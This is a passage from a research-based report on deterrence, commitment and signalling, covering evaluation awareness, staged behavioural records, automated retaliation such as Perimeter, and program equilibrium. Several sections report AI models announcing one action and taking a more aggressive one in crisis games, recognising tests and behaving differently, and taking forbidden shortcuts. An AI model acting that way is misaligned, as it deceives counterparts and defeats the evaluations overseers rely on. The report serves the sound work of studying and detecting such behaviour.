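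A system can also build a misleading record without a second program. Each turn in Payne's crisis games, the models announced an intended action before choosing the real one. At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once the crisis reached nuclear levels, 70% of Claude's mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. Rivals rated Claude's recent signals "not credible" only 8% of the time, compared with 21% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini acted more aggressively than announced at every level, so it never earned much trust.

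For 18 turns of one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced more aggressive moves than it made. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern and forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents then raised to full-scale nuclear war. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation. There is little evidence that GPT-5.2 planned it, since its stated reasoning for the final move was about stopping the enemy before the deadline, not about having lulled it. Claude's explanations, by contrast, acknowledge that it was deliberately going beyond its signals. A rival who relied on either model's record would have underestimated how far it would go.

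### Behaviour that changes under test

A system may treat a test differently from real use even if its owner has staged nothing. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed model in each company's family did best. The models were asked directly, and they probably notice less unprompted.

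In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning a possible test in 20% of cases to 80% over its training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed such mentions by altering the model's internal activity, the model sometimes misbehaved more in scenarios designed to tempt it. By 2026 an outside evaluator had declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

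The direction of the effect varies. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

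A small experiment on a newer model found the opposite. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. By peralice's own account the findings are tentative, and they come from a single, rather obvious trap. Anthropic's own audits do suggest that evaluation awareness is becoming more common. Anthropic judged that it had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but did not report how much it changed behaviour or in which direction (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

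These results come from the developers of the systems or from people with easy access to them. A rival's analysts have less access, and their probes may be easier to recognise. The analysts can treat whether the system has detected a test as a condition that may affect its behaviour, like night and day for the patrol, and list a type whose behaviour depends on it. Suppose they give probability 0.6 to a restrained patrol, 0.3 to an aggressive one and 0.1 to a performer that is restrained only when it recognises a test. After a long run of restrained responses to obvious tests, the aggressive type is almost ruled out, and the performer's probability has risen from 0.1 to about 0.14.

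### Signs of a staged record

The following patterns are more likely if someone has staged the record, but each also has an innocent explanation, so an analyst should use them to adjust probabilities, not to prove staging.

| Pattern in the record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The system behaves better in exercises and demonstrations than in routine use | Operators prepare for exercises, and exercises are simpler |
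| It is reliable when little is at stake, and no record exists for high stakes | High-stakes situations are rare |
| Its behaviour changes soon after outsiders start watching, or just before negotiations | The owner installed a routine update |
| It makes fewer mistakes than its sensors and equipment should allow | The analysts overestimate the noise |
| No fixed goal explains its responses | It follows a habit or is still learning |
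| The record would lead the observer to do what another listed type wants | The counterpart really is the type it appears to be |

The last pattern is the most useful because an analyst can check for it before collecting any data. The analyst works out what response each type on the list would provoke, and which other types would benefit from that response. In the poacher game, a type-A poacher would benefit if the ranger planned for type B, but a type-B poacher who posed as type A would lose half a point a day. Behaviour typical of type A is therefore good evidence of type A, but behaviour typical of type B is poor evidence of type B because a type-A poacher has reason to imitate it.

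### Making a false record expensive

A record is more convincing if an impostor would have had to give up a lot to produce it. In the ranger's trial, a type-A poacher earns 0.6 a day by being honest and loses 0.2 a day by posing, so posing sacrifices 0.8 a day. After the trial, posing brings in 1 a day. Over a 100-day season without the remedy, posing is therefore worthwhile unless the trial lasts at least 56 days. Raising the stakes of each trial day would shorten the trial needed. An analyst should give little weight to a system's good conduct when nothing tempted it to behave otherwise.

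A long trial is an imperfect defence, because a very patient impostor can outlast almost any trial and the observer also loses while it runs. Against a type-B poacher, the ranger loses about 0.2 a day during the trial, 40 times the daily loss from the remedy. If the modeller can find a response that gives impostors nothing to gain, using it loses less than waiting them out.

If the tests vary, an impostor has to recognise every kind. Suppose the performing patrol fails to spot one test in ten and then responds aggressively. Its chance of passing all 50 tests is about 0.5%, and a clean record cuts the probability that the patrol is performing from 10% to under 0.1%. This works only if the tests differ enough for the misses to be independent. Fifty copies of a test that the system recognises give no more evidence than one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise describes combining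 fixed tests with monitoring in training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from ordinary situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. The models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its predictions were sometimes far off, though, and one form of cheating was 21 times as common after release as predicted.

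Analysts cannot run a copy of a rival's patrol system, but they can record how it treats ordinary traffic. If the owner cannot tell which boats the analysts are following, the system has to keep up the pretence with every boat on every crossing. That would burden the owner nearly as much as actually adopting the policy being faked.

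## When handing a decision to a machine makes a threat believable

An owner can make a threat believable without a long record by giving the decision to a machine and announcing that it has done so. The other side's analysts then have some evidence about the policy besides its observed behaviour, and they have to judge how much weight to give it.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

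| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the game of chicken, each driver wants to drive on if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will drive on. In one equilibrium, each drives on at random one time in ten, so they crash in one game in a hundred on average. If driver A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where driver B can see it, B has to choose between losing 1 by swerving and losing 10 by crashing. B therefore swerves, and A does better for having given up the option to swerve.

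Thomas Schelling worked out the general argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat is a rule for responding, and Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) point out that carrying it out hurts the threatener as well as the target. The target therefore has reason to doubt that the threatener would go through with it. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) lists three ways to remove the doubt: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's own later payoffs, and manipulating risk. Throwing away the steering wheel and automating retaliation are both examples of the first.

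People made threats believable by delegating decisions before they could delegate them to machines. Schelling (1980) describes a negotiator who sends an agent with instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and makes sure the other side can see this. For example, a messenger might carry a final offer too far to receive new orders before the deadline. Software can make a threat believable in the same way if nobody can recall it.

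Schelling also describes how the tactic can fail. He imagines a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer absolutely final. Whoever says it first wins, because the other side can only take the offer or leave it. But if the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign its final offer before the other's arrives, and then no deal is possible. Similarly, two states that secretly automate their retaliation in the same year may each commit without knowing that the other has.

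### Sunk costs, tied hands and machines

In 1997, James Fearon compared two ways a state can show resolve. A state sinks costs when it spends resources now that it can't get back, for instance by holding a large exercise. The exercise is convincing if it would be too expensive for a state that was only bluffing. A state ties its hands when it makes backing down later more damaging, for instance when its leader promises voters to defend an ally. The promise hurts the leader only if someone challenges it and the leader breaks it.

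Fearon found that tying its hands gives a state a higher payoff on average, because it loses nothing when the threat works. It is also more dangerous, because a state that would have backed down may have to fight. The domestic penalty for backing down from a public threat is called an audience cost. Surveys and case studies find that audience costs exist, but there is weaker evidence that they are large enough to bind a leader. A machine that retaliates automatically ties the state's hands more tightly, because nobody can back down.

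Automation makes a threat more credible only if the other side knows about it, believes that nobody can override it, and knows what triggers it. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* similarly states that any deterrent threat requires the adversary to receive and understand it. Economists have studied the first of the three conditions most closely because it is surprisingly easy to undermine.

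### Commitments that the other side sees imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the second player has a slight chance of misreading the first player's choice. Applied to the patrol, his example has an owner who either installs a system that intercepts every boat or leaves the job to an officer, who is cheaper and more lenient. A smuggler then decides whether to enter. The owner's payoff is listed first.

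| | Smuggler stays away | Smuggler enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner installs the machine** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Owner relies on the officer** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the smuggler does, the owner earns one more point with the officer than with the machine. If the smuggler knows nothing about the owner's choice, the owner therefore relies on the officer, the smuggler enters, and each gets 4. If the smuggler sees the choice perfectly, the owner does better by installing the machine. The smuggler then stays away, because staying away gives 2 and entering gives 1, and the owner gets 5.

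Now suppose the smuggler learns of the choice from a spy whose report is wrong one time in a hundred. If everyone is certain that the owner will install the machine, a smuggler who hears that there is no machine will conclude that the spy is mistaken and stay away anyway. The owner can then leave the machine out and earn 6, so the machine can't be part of any equilibrium in which the players choose without randomising. In the only such equilibrium, both get 4, so the benefit of moving first disappears unless the spy is never wrong.

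Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. Suppose the spy is wrong 1% of the time and the owner installs the machine 99% of the time. A report of no machine is then equally likely to be a mistake (0.99 × 0.01) or the truth (0.01 × 0.99), and with these payoffs the smuggler is indifferent between staying away and trying. The smuggler stays away after every report of a machine and after 49% of reports of no machine. This makes the owner indifferent too, so neither side can gain by changing. The owner averages 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. If the spy is wrong 10% of the time, the owner installs the machine 90% of the time and averages 4.88.

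The owner's occasional failure to commit gives the smuggler a reason to listen to the spy. Turocy (2016) computed the equilibria for different levels of accuracy in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* and found that one with frequent commitment exists when the report is right at least three-quarters of the time. At 99% accuracy there are two other equilibria, Bagwell's and one in which the owner rarely commits, so the outcome depends on which equilibrium the players expect. Van Damme and Hurkens give theoretical reasons for expecting the one that favours the owner. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that slight noise nearly always leaves at least one of the noise-free outcomes approximately intact.

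Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two views with students in Berlin, who played a similar game for small sums of money. The first mover chose whether to commit, and the second mover received a signal that was wrong with a known probability. Nobody played the same partner twice in the main sessions. The table shows how many first movers committed.

| Chance of a wrong signal | First round | Last round |
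|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10% noise, most first movers started out playing as Bagwell predicted, but they learned that commitment worked. Second movers mostly believed the signal, ignoring it in only 16 of the 212 cases where it indicated that the first mover had committed. Bagwell's argument requires a second mover who dismisses evidence because it conflicts with the expected equilibrium, and few people reasoned that way.

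An adversary's analysts might doubt the signal, since their job is to consider whether it could be false. They also don't know the error rate, which the experimenters told participants in the instructions, and they may have to pay to find out whether the machine exists. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of looking eliminates the benefit of commitment. If the smuggler is sure the machine is there, checking is a waste of money, and if nobody checks, the owner has no reason to install it. The benefit returns if the players are only approximately rational, as the Berlin students seem to have been.

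### Machines with secret instructions

Often the other side knows that a machine makes the decision but not what it will decide. Economists have studied a similar case, in which a player, the principal, hires an agent under a contract that nobody else can see. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that, in the basic case, such contracts produce only outcomes that were already equilibria of the game between the principals themselves. Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai studied the same question in *Unobserved Delegation* (1997).

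In a simple bargaining game, two states have ten fishing licences to divide. The first proposes a split, and the second uses software with hidden instructions to accept or refuse it. If the software refuses, neither state gets any licences. If the first state could read the instructions, the second would write "refuse anything below nine" and get nine.

When the instructions are secret, there are several equilibria. In one, the first state expects the software to accept anything, so it offers one licence. The second state, expecting this offer, does best to let the software accept it. In another, the first state expects the software to refuse anything below nine, so it offers nine. The second state loses nothing by giving those instructions, because the software never has to refuse an offer.

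The second equilibrium is hard to believe when people make the decision on the spot, since a negotiator who receives an offer of one would rather take it than get nothing. Software with fixed instructions could refuse, which makes the tough outcome possible, but secret instructions give the first state no reason to expect it. Announcing that a machine will decide has little effect on the analysts' beliefs if their list already includes both lenient and strict machines.

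A threat is harder to believe when a learned system carries it out, since the system may not follow the rule that its owner announces. Schelling noticed that convincing commitments usually rest on a principle rather than an arbitrary number, since it is hard to believe that someone will hold out for exactly $2.0714. Others can recognise a rule like "intercept any armed vessel past the line", but the system's actual rule is probably closer to "intercept any vessel that the network scores above 0.83", and nobody outside can tell when a boat has broken that rule.

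### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the best-known example of automated retaliation, although it left the final decision to people. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), it entered service in January 1985. It was a backup in case an attack destroyed the normal chain of command. Rockets in protected silos would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

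Nicholas Thompson described the sequence in *Wired* in 2009. A senior official first had to switch the system on, presumably in a crisis. It then monitored sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shaking and radiation. If it detected them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it could, and no more signs of attack followed for some time, it shut down, on the assumption that somebody able to give orders was alive. If it could not, it passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without the officers.

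Perimeter met none of the three conditions during the Cold War. American leaders didn't know that it existed or what would trigger it, and even if they had, they would still have had to guess whether a few officers in a bunker would launch. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described the system publicly in *The New York Times* in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

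Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, told Thompson that the system was meant partly to restrain the Soviet leadership. A leader with an ambiguous warning of attack might feel forced to launch before the missiles landed. With Perimeter, the leader could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This benefit required only that the Soviet leaders trust the machine, whatever their enemies believed.

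A public Perimeter might also have deterred an attack aimed at killing the leadership, because the attacker would have known that killing the leaders wouldn't prevent retaliation. But disclosing enough to be convincing would have meant describing the sensors and communications, which an enemy could have tried to disable or deceive. The same conflict between credibility and security applies to any automated threat.

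In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was still in service. His statement is some evidence that a system exists, but weak evidence about the officers' role, since Russia would benefit from saying this whether the officers had a decisive vote or no vote at all.

### Committing to the signal instead of the response

In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) propose automating a state's signals of resolve, which is less dangerous than automating the decision to fight. The state commits to a signalling rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. When a dispute arises, the rule determines the signal, but the state stays free to fight or back down.

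In one set of payoffs from the paper's illustrations, a defender values the oil platform it holds at 3 if it is resolved and 0.8 if it is not. War would reduce its payoff by 1.5, and it would have a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to a resolved defender and −1.02 to an unresolved one. Giving up the platform is worth 0, so only a resolved defender would choose to fight.

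The challenger's value for the platform, v, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5, and a war would cost it 0.4. If it believes that the defender will fight with probability μ, it attacks when

$$v > \frac{0.4\,\mu}{1-0.6\,\mu}.$$

A challenger that is certain of no fight always attacks, and one that is certain of a fight attacks only if v is above 1. A third of challengers have v above 1, so they attack whatever they believe.

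Suppose the defender signals by sinking costs, without committing to a rule in advance. An unresolved defender would gain 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53, by passing as resolved, because that would deter two-thirds of challengers. A resolved defender therefore has to spend about 0.53 on exercises to set itself apart.

A defender that has fixed a rule in advance, such as "hold an exercise if resolved, and do nothing if not", can reveal its type with even the smallest noticeable exercise, which here lowers its payoff by 0.1. The challenger knows the rule and knows that the defender can't break it, so an unresolved defender can't imitate a resolved one. Without such a rule, the signal would have to lower the defender's payoff enough to deter imitation.

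The defender can save even more if it is probably resolved. If the chance of resolve is 80%, the rule above has it hold an exercise 80% of the time, at an average cost of 0.08. If it reverses the rule and holds an exercise only when unresolved, it does so 20% of the time, at an average cost of 0.02. The challenger can then infer resolve from the absence of an exercise, and that the defender will give way from its presence. Sawada and colleagues call this the reversal of meaning, and prove under fairly mild assumptions that it is optimal whenever resolve is more likely than not.

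The table compares the methods when there is an 80% chance that the defender is resolved. In the first tied-hands row, the defender can lose at most 0.6 by backing down. In the second, it can lose 1.02 or more, which is enough to make even an unresolved defender fight.

| Method | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, no rule in advance | 1.25 | 27% |
| Sunk cost under an advance rule | 1.66 | 27% |
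| Tied hands, small cost of backing down | 1.17 | 46% |
| Tied hands, large cost of backing down | 1.72 | 33% |

When the penalty for backing down is small, an unresolved defender bluffs about nine times in ten. Challengers know this, so more of them attack, and some end up at war with a resolved defender. When the penalty is large, nobody bluffs, but an unresolved defender has to fight any challenger that attacks. The advance rule avoids both problems, because war occurs only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that nobody could deter. Compared with an ordinary sunk cost, the rule lowers the cost of signalling and leaves the chance of war unchanged.

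A machine that always fights produces the last row of the table, provided that challengers are certain it will fight. In that case, it is slightly better for its owner than an advance rule. If challengers think there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off, the share of them it deters falls from 67% to 52%. If in fact nobody can switch it off, the chance of war then rises from 33% to 48%.

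Sawada and colleagues suggest two ways to fix the rule in advance, laws and automated algorithms. They see precedents in systems such as the American DEFCON scale, which links levels of threat to costly states of readiness. One day during the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert because the Russians would notice immediately, although the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An algorithm could go further by assessing the state's resolve and then ordering a military exercise, or firing ammunition where it would hurt nobody.

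The weak point is the assessment of how much a government cares about a platform. Its officials know this, but the software has to get it from them or estimate it from other data. Officials who find that they are unresolved have a strong reason to enter a false answer. An unresolved defender that cheats gains about 0.43 under the ordinary rule and about 0.63 under the reversed rule, where cheating also saves the cost of the exercise that would have exposed it. The reversed rule is therefore cheaper but more tempting to break. Sawada and colleagues leave to future work the case in which the defender can sometimes alter the plan or intervene in the algorithm.

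The model also makes it hard to infer resolve from behaviour, since two states may hold the same exercise, one because it will fight and the other because it won't. An analyst who takes every costly exercise as a sign of resolve would misread the second state every time. The analyst can correct this mistake from the record only if it includes both challenges that followed exercises and challenges that followed silence, and a state may have faced few of either.

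### When each side can read the other's code

The doubts about machines would shrink if each side could read the other's program. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies this case. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and then chooses an action.

Suppose the firm and its rival play the pricing game for a single week. Without programs, both post Low and earn 5. Suppose instead that both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, post High. Otherwise, post Low." Both then post High and earn 10. If the rival submits anything else, the firm's program posts Low and the rival earns at most 5, so neither gains by changing programs. The threat to post Low is credible because the rival can read it and the firm cannot reconsider later. More generally, such programs can support any outcome possible in the game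 that gives each player at least what it could guarantee alone.

Comparing programs' texts is fragile, since an added space would make two identical strategies look different. FairBot, a program from 2014, instead cooperates, by posting High, if and only if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Against a program that always posts Low there is no such proof, so FairBot posts Low. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, shows that they cooperate. It states that if a formal system can prove that "a proof of P would make P true", it can prove P itself. The two programs' rules establish that a proof of mutual cooperation would make them cooperate, so the proof exists and both post High.

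Proofs of this kind work for small programs written for the purpose. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. Neural networks are also hard to use as inputs to one another, a problem that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls a "representational bottleneck". A network that took another network's weights as input would need room for millions or billions of numbers, and the second network would then have to grow to read the first. The weights also describe behaviour poorly, since shuffling the units inside a layer can produce a very different list of weights without changing what the network does.

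Lin and colleagues therefore write policies as ordinary code that a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, can read. The model reads the other player's program, writes one in response, and improves it using feedback from test runs and the resulting scores. Then the players swap roles. In three small games where both players want to coordinate, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, results were unstable and got worse in later rounds, so the researchers kept the best pair of programs from an earlier round.

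This is still some way from program equilibrium between adversaries. All the tasks were cooperative, so neither player had a reason to hide or disguise its code. The language model saw the other player's code while writing each program, but the finished programs don't read each other during play, so if one player changed its program afterwards, the other's would not automatically respond. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with an earlier study of language models in games where players can see each other's code.

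Reading the code for an adversary's system is not enough to show that a threat is believable, because the adversary could publish one program and control the drones with another.

### What an outsider could check

A modeller who can't read the whole policy may still be able to check some claims about it. The patrol's owner could let inspectors confirm that the interception system has no switch for calling it off, or keep a sealed copy of the software that both sides can test. Inspectors could then compare digital fingerprints of the running program and the copy to check whether they are identical, without seeing the code of either.

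Such checks can be useful even if they are imperfect. In Bagwell's game, a report that is right 90% of the time can support almost as much commitment as a perfect one. Inspections can also miss a change of program. If the owner runs a different program one week in ten, and an inspector arrives unannounced once a month, the chance of catching it within a year is about 72%. With advance notice, the owner could avoid detection altogether.

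A threat is usually much easier to check than a promise of restraint. It typically requires evidence that something exists and works, which an owner can demonstrate, although a demonstration can be staged. A promise of restraint is harder to check because it requires evidence that something doesn't exist or won't happen.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the hardest version of such a promise. They suppose the United States might develop AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is certain, or even possible. But a rival that feared for its survival might attack first, so the United States could benefit from showing that it wouldn't use the advantage to destroy anyone.

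Sunk costs are a poor way to signal restraint. They separate resolved states from unresolved ones because a resolved state has more to gain from being believed. But an aggressive United States would gain more than a restrained one from appearing restrained, because it could lull its rivals until it had the advantage. It would therefore bear any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Tied hands are better in principle, but a country that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation. Its intentions could also change once it had the power, so even a sincere promise today is weak evidence of how the people who held that power later would behave.

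Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make the feared action difficult or impossible. An outsider would have to verify that the AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous abilities or would reliably refuse to use them, and that there are no other powerful systems it doesn't know about. Checking the known systems is hard because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Ruling out secret data centres might require tracking a large share of the country's computing power. A guarantee would also have to cover the systems that today's models help to build.

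Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack would be a narrower guarantee. The electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which prevent unauthorised use, are a partial precedent, but they constrain individuals and leave the military as a whole free to launch. A weapon that automatically detected whether an attack was under way would have the same problem as the patrol system, because the outsider would need to know what it classifies as an attack.

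A different approach is to hold something valuable in another country as a guarantee. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An inspector can verify that the chips are there, which is much easier than verifying what a model won't do. But the gains from dominance might far exceed the value of the chips, and a dominant country might be able to take them back by force.

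Much weaker assurances may be enough if the rival is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival would attack first only if it put the chance of its own destruction above 10%. If it were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage, it would need to be at least 90% confident of American restraint. But if it thought there was a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 40% chance that the United States would get it if so, then 50% confidence would be enough. The assurance may not need to be permanent either, since a rival that expects to catch up within five years needs one that lasts only that long.

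## How people read threats and actions by machines

The theory of tied hands predicts that a threat is more believable when a machine will carry it out. The prediction is about the other side's beliefs, so researchers can test it by presenting people with such a threat and asking how they would respond.

### An automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ran three survey experiments in Britain. Every respondent read a story set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a country Britain and the other NATO members have promised to defend. Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

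In one version of the story, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, AI systems would make that decision and launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the launch system was switched on.

Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support crossing the line. The table shows how answers differed between the automated version and the other one.

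| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28% against 26%) |

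In the 2023 survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Russia's line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% under the non-automated one. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version. Many respondents probably thought Russia was bluffing.

For the 2024 survey of the public, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real launch system might include an override. Respondents therefore no longer read that nobody could stop the machine, one of the conditions for tying one's hands. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to back down was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

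The MPs read the 2024 wording. Because there were only 117 of them, each read both versions, in random order. This gives more precise results from a small sample but makes the experiment's purpose easier to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of respondents adjusting their answers to suit the researchers. A difference of nine percentage points still amounts to only ten or eleven MPs.

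*Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports MPs' responses to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1% after the automated one. Making the threat explicit accounted for 4.2 points of the 4.8-point increase among MPs.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to hurt Russia by making it look more dangerous and increasing support for military spending. The 2023 survey showed no significant effect on either outcome. Respondents already saw Russia as very threatening after any nuclear threat, so automation could add little.

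### Why MPs might back down without believing the threat more

The MPs were less willing to cross the line under the automated threat, even though they did not think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the machine, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a person unsure about a catastrophic outcome takes the path that avoids it. The other is that an MP who backed down could more easily justify it to voters by pointing to an unprecedented automated system.

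The explanation from uncertainty has to assume that MPs dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion and have often found in experiments. Suppose one MP is sure that the chance of nuclear use is 39%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 19% or 59%. The overall chance is 39% for both, so they would choose alike if they cared only about expected outcomes. The explanation from political cover predicts that the effect would shrink if MPs could decide in secret. The survey did not test either idea.

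A threat gives people a reason to stay behind a line only if crossing it adds to the danger. In the 2023 survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use after a crossing by 12.3 points, but it raised their estimate of the chance of an accident without a crossing by slightly more. The extra danger from crossing therefore hardly changed, and a respondent who compared the two risks had no new reason to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could persuade a target to back down. That would be reasonable if backing down ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off, but the danger would remain if the system stayed on.

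In all three surveys, respondents read that the threat was real and, in the automated version, that the machine was on. A government in a real crisis would seldom have such firm confirmation. The 12.3-point effect would fall to about 6 points for someone who thought the machine had a 50% chance of existing and would treat the threat as an ordinary one if it didn't. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of such doubt to later research, but they expect even an uncertain claim to add some credibility if people think it might be true.

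### What people assume about machine opponents

The respondents had never seen a Russian launch system in action, so they had to rely on general ideas about machines. Economists have measured some of these ideas by having people play games for money against software.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment with a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to choose 50 should go lower, and a player who expects them to reason that way should go lower still. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the game's equilibrium. The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero was 4.2% against students and 15.3%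 against the chatbots.

Of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots, six said the chatbots would reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate so that everyone shared the prize. Both chatbots chose 50, and any guess below 50 beat them. These students therefore won despite being wrong about their opponents, and they could not have learned of their mistake from winning.

Every student played against people first, which weakens the comparison because they may have become better at the game by the time they played the chatbots. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people was the first task. Without that session, the gap between the average guesses shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The chatbots were also 2023 versions, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

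People do not always change their play when they face machines. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) invited people to divide 100 campaign trips among nine states in a version of Colonel Blotto, with states in place of battlefields. Just over 200 people entered each of three tournaments, one against people only and two that also included strategies from language models. Entrants could submit a different plan for each tournament but changed little between them. People took all the top ten places in both tournaments that included language models.

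In the guessing game, people who think that machines reason further can adjust by choosing a lower number. Colonel Blotto has no such obvious adjustment, because no plan beats all the others. The entrants may have believed that language models would play differently but not known how to respond.

How a machine is described can matter as much as the fact that it is a machine. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, studied an auction for a 100-point prize in which both bidders pay their final bids but only the higher bidder wins it. A player who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by stopping, but would lose only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The rival then faces the same choice, so bids can climb far above the value of the prize. A crisis can escalate in the same way, since neither side can recover what it has already spent.

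The 1,395 participants played 30 rounds against the same opponent, either a person or one of two AI programs. Beforehand, they read a true but sometimes vague description of the opponent. Ferraz and Houf varied the descriptions and the opponents separately to measure the effect of each. The median price was 56.2 among people who played against a person and had read only that they faced "an opponent". The table shows how much each description changed the median price for a given opponent.

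| Participants read that the opponent was or might be | Change in median price |
|---|---|
| A human | +6.7 |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3, not significant |
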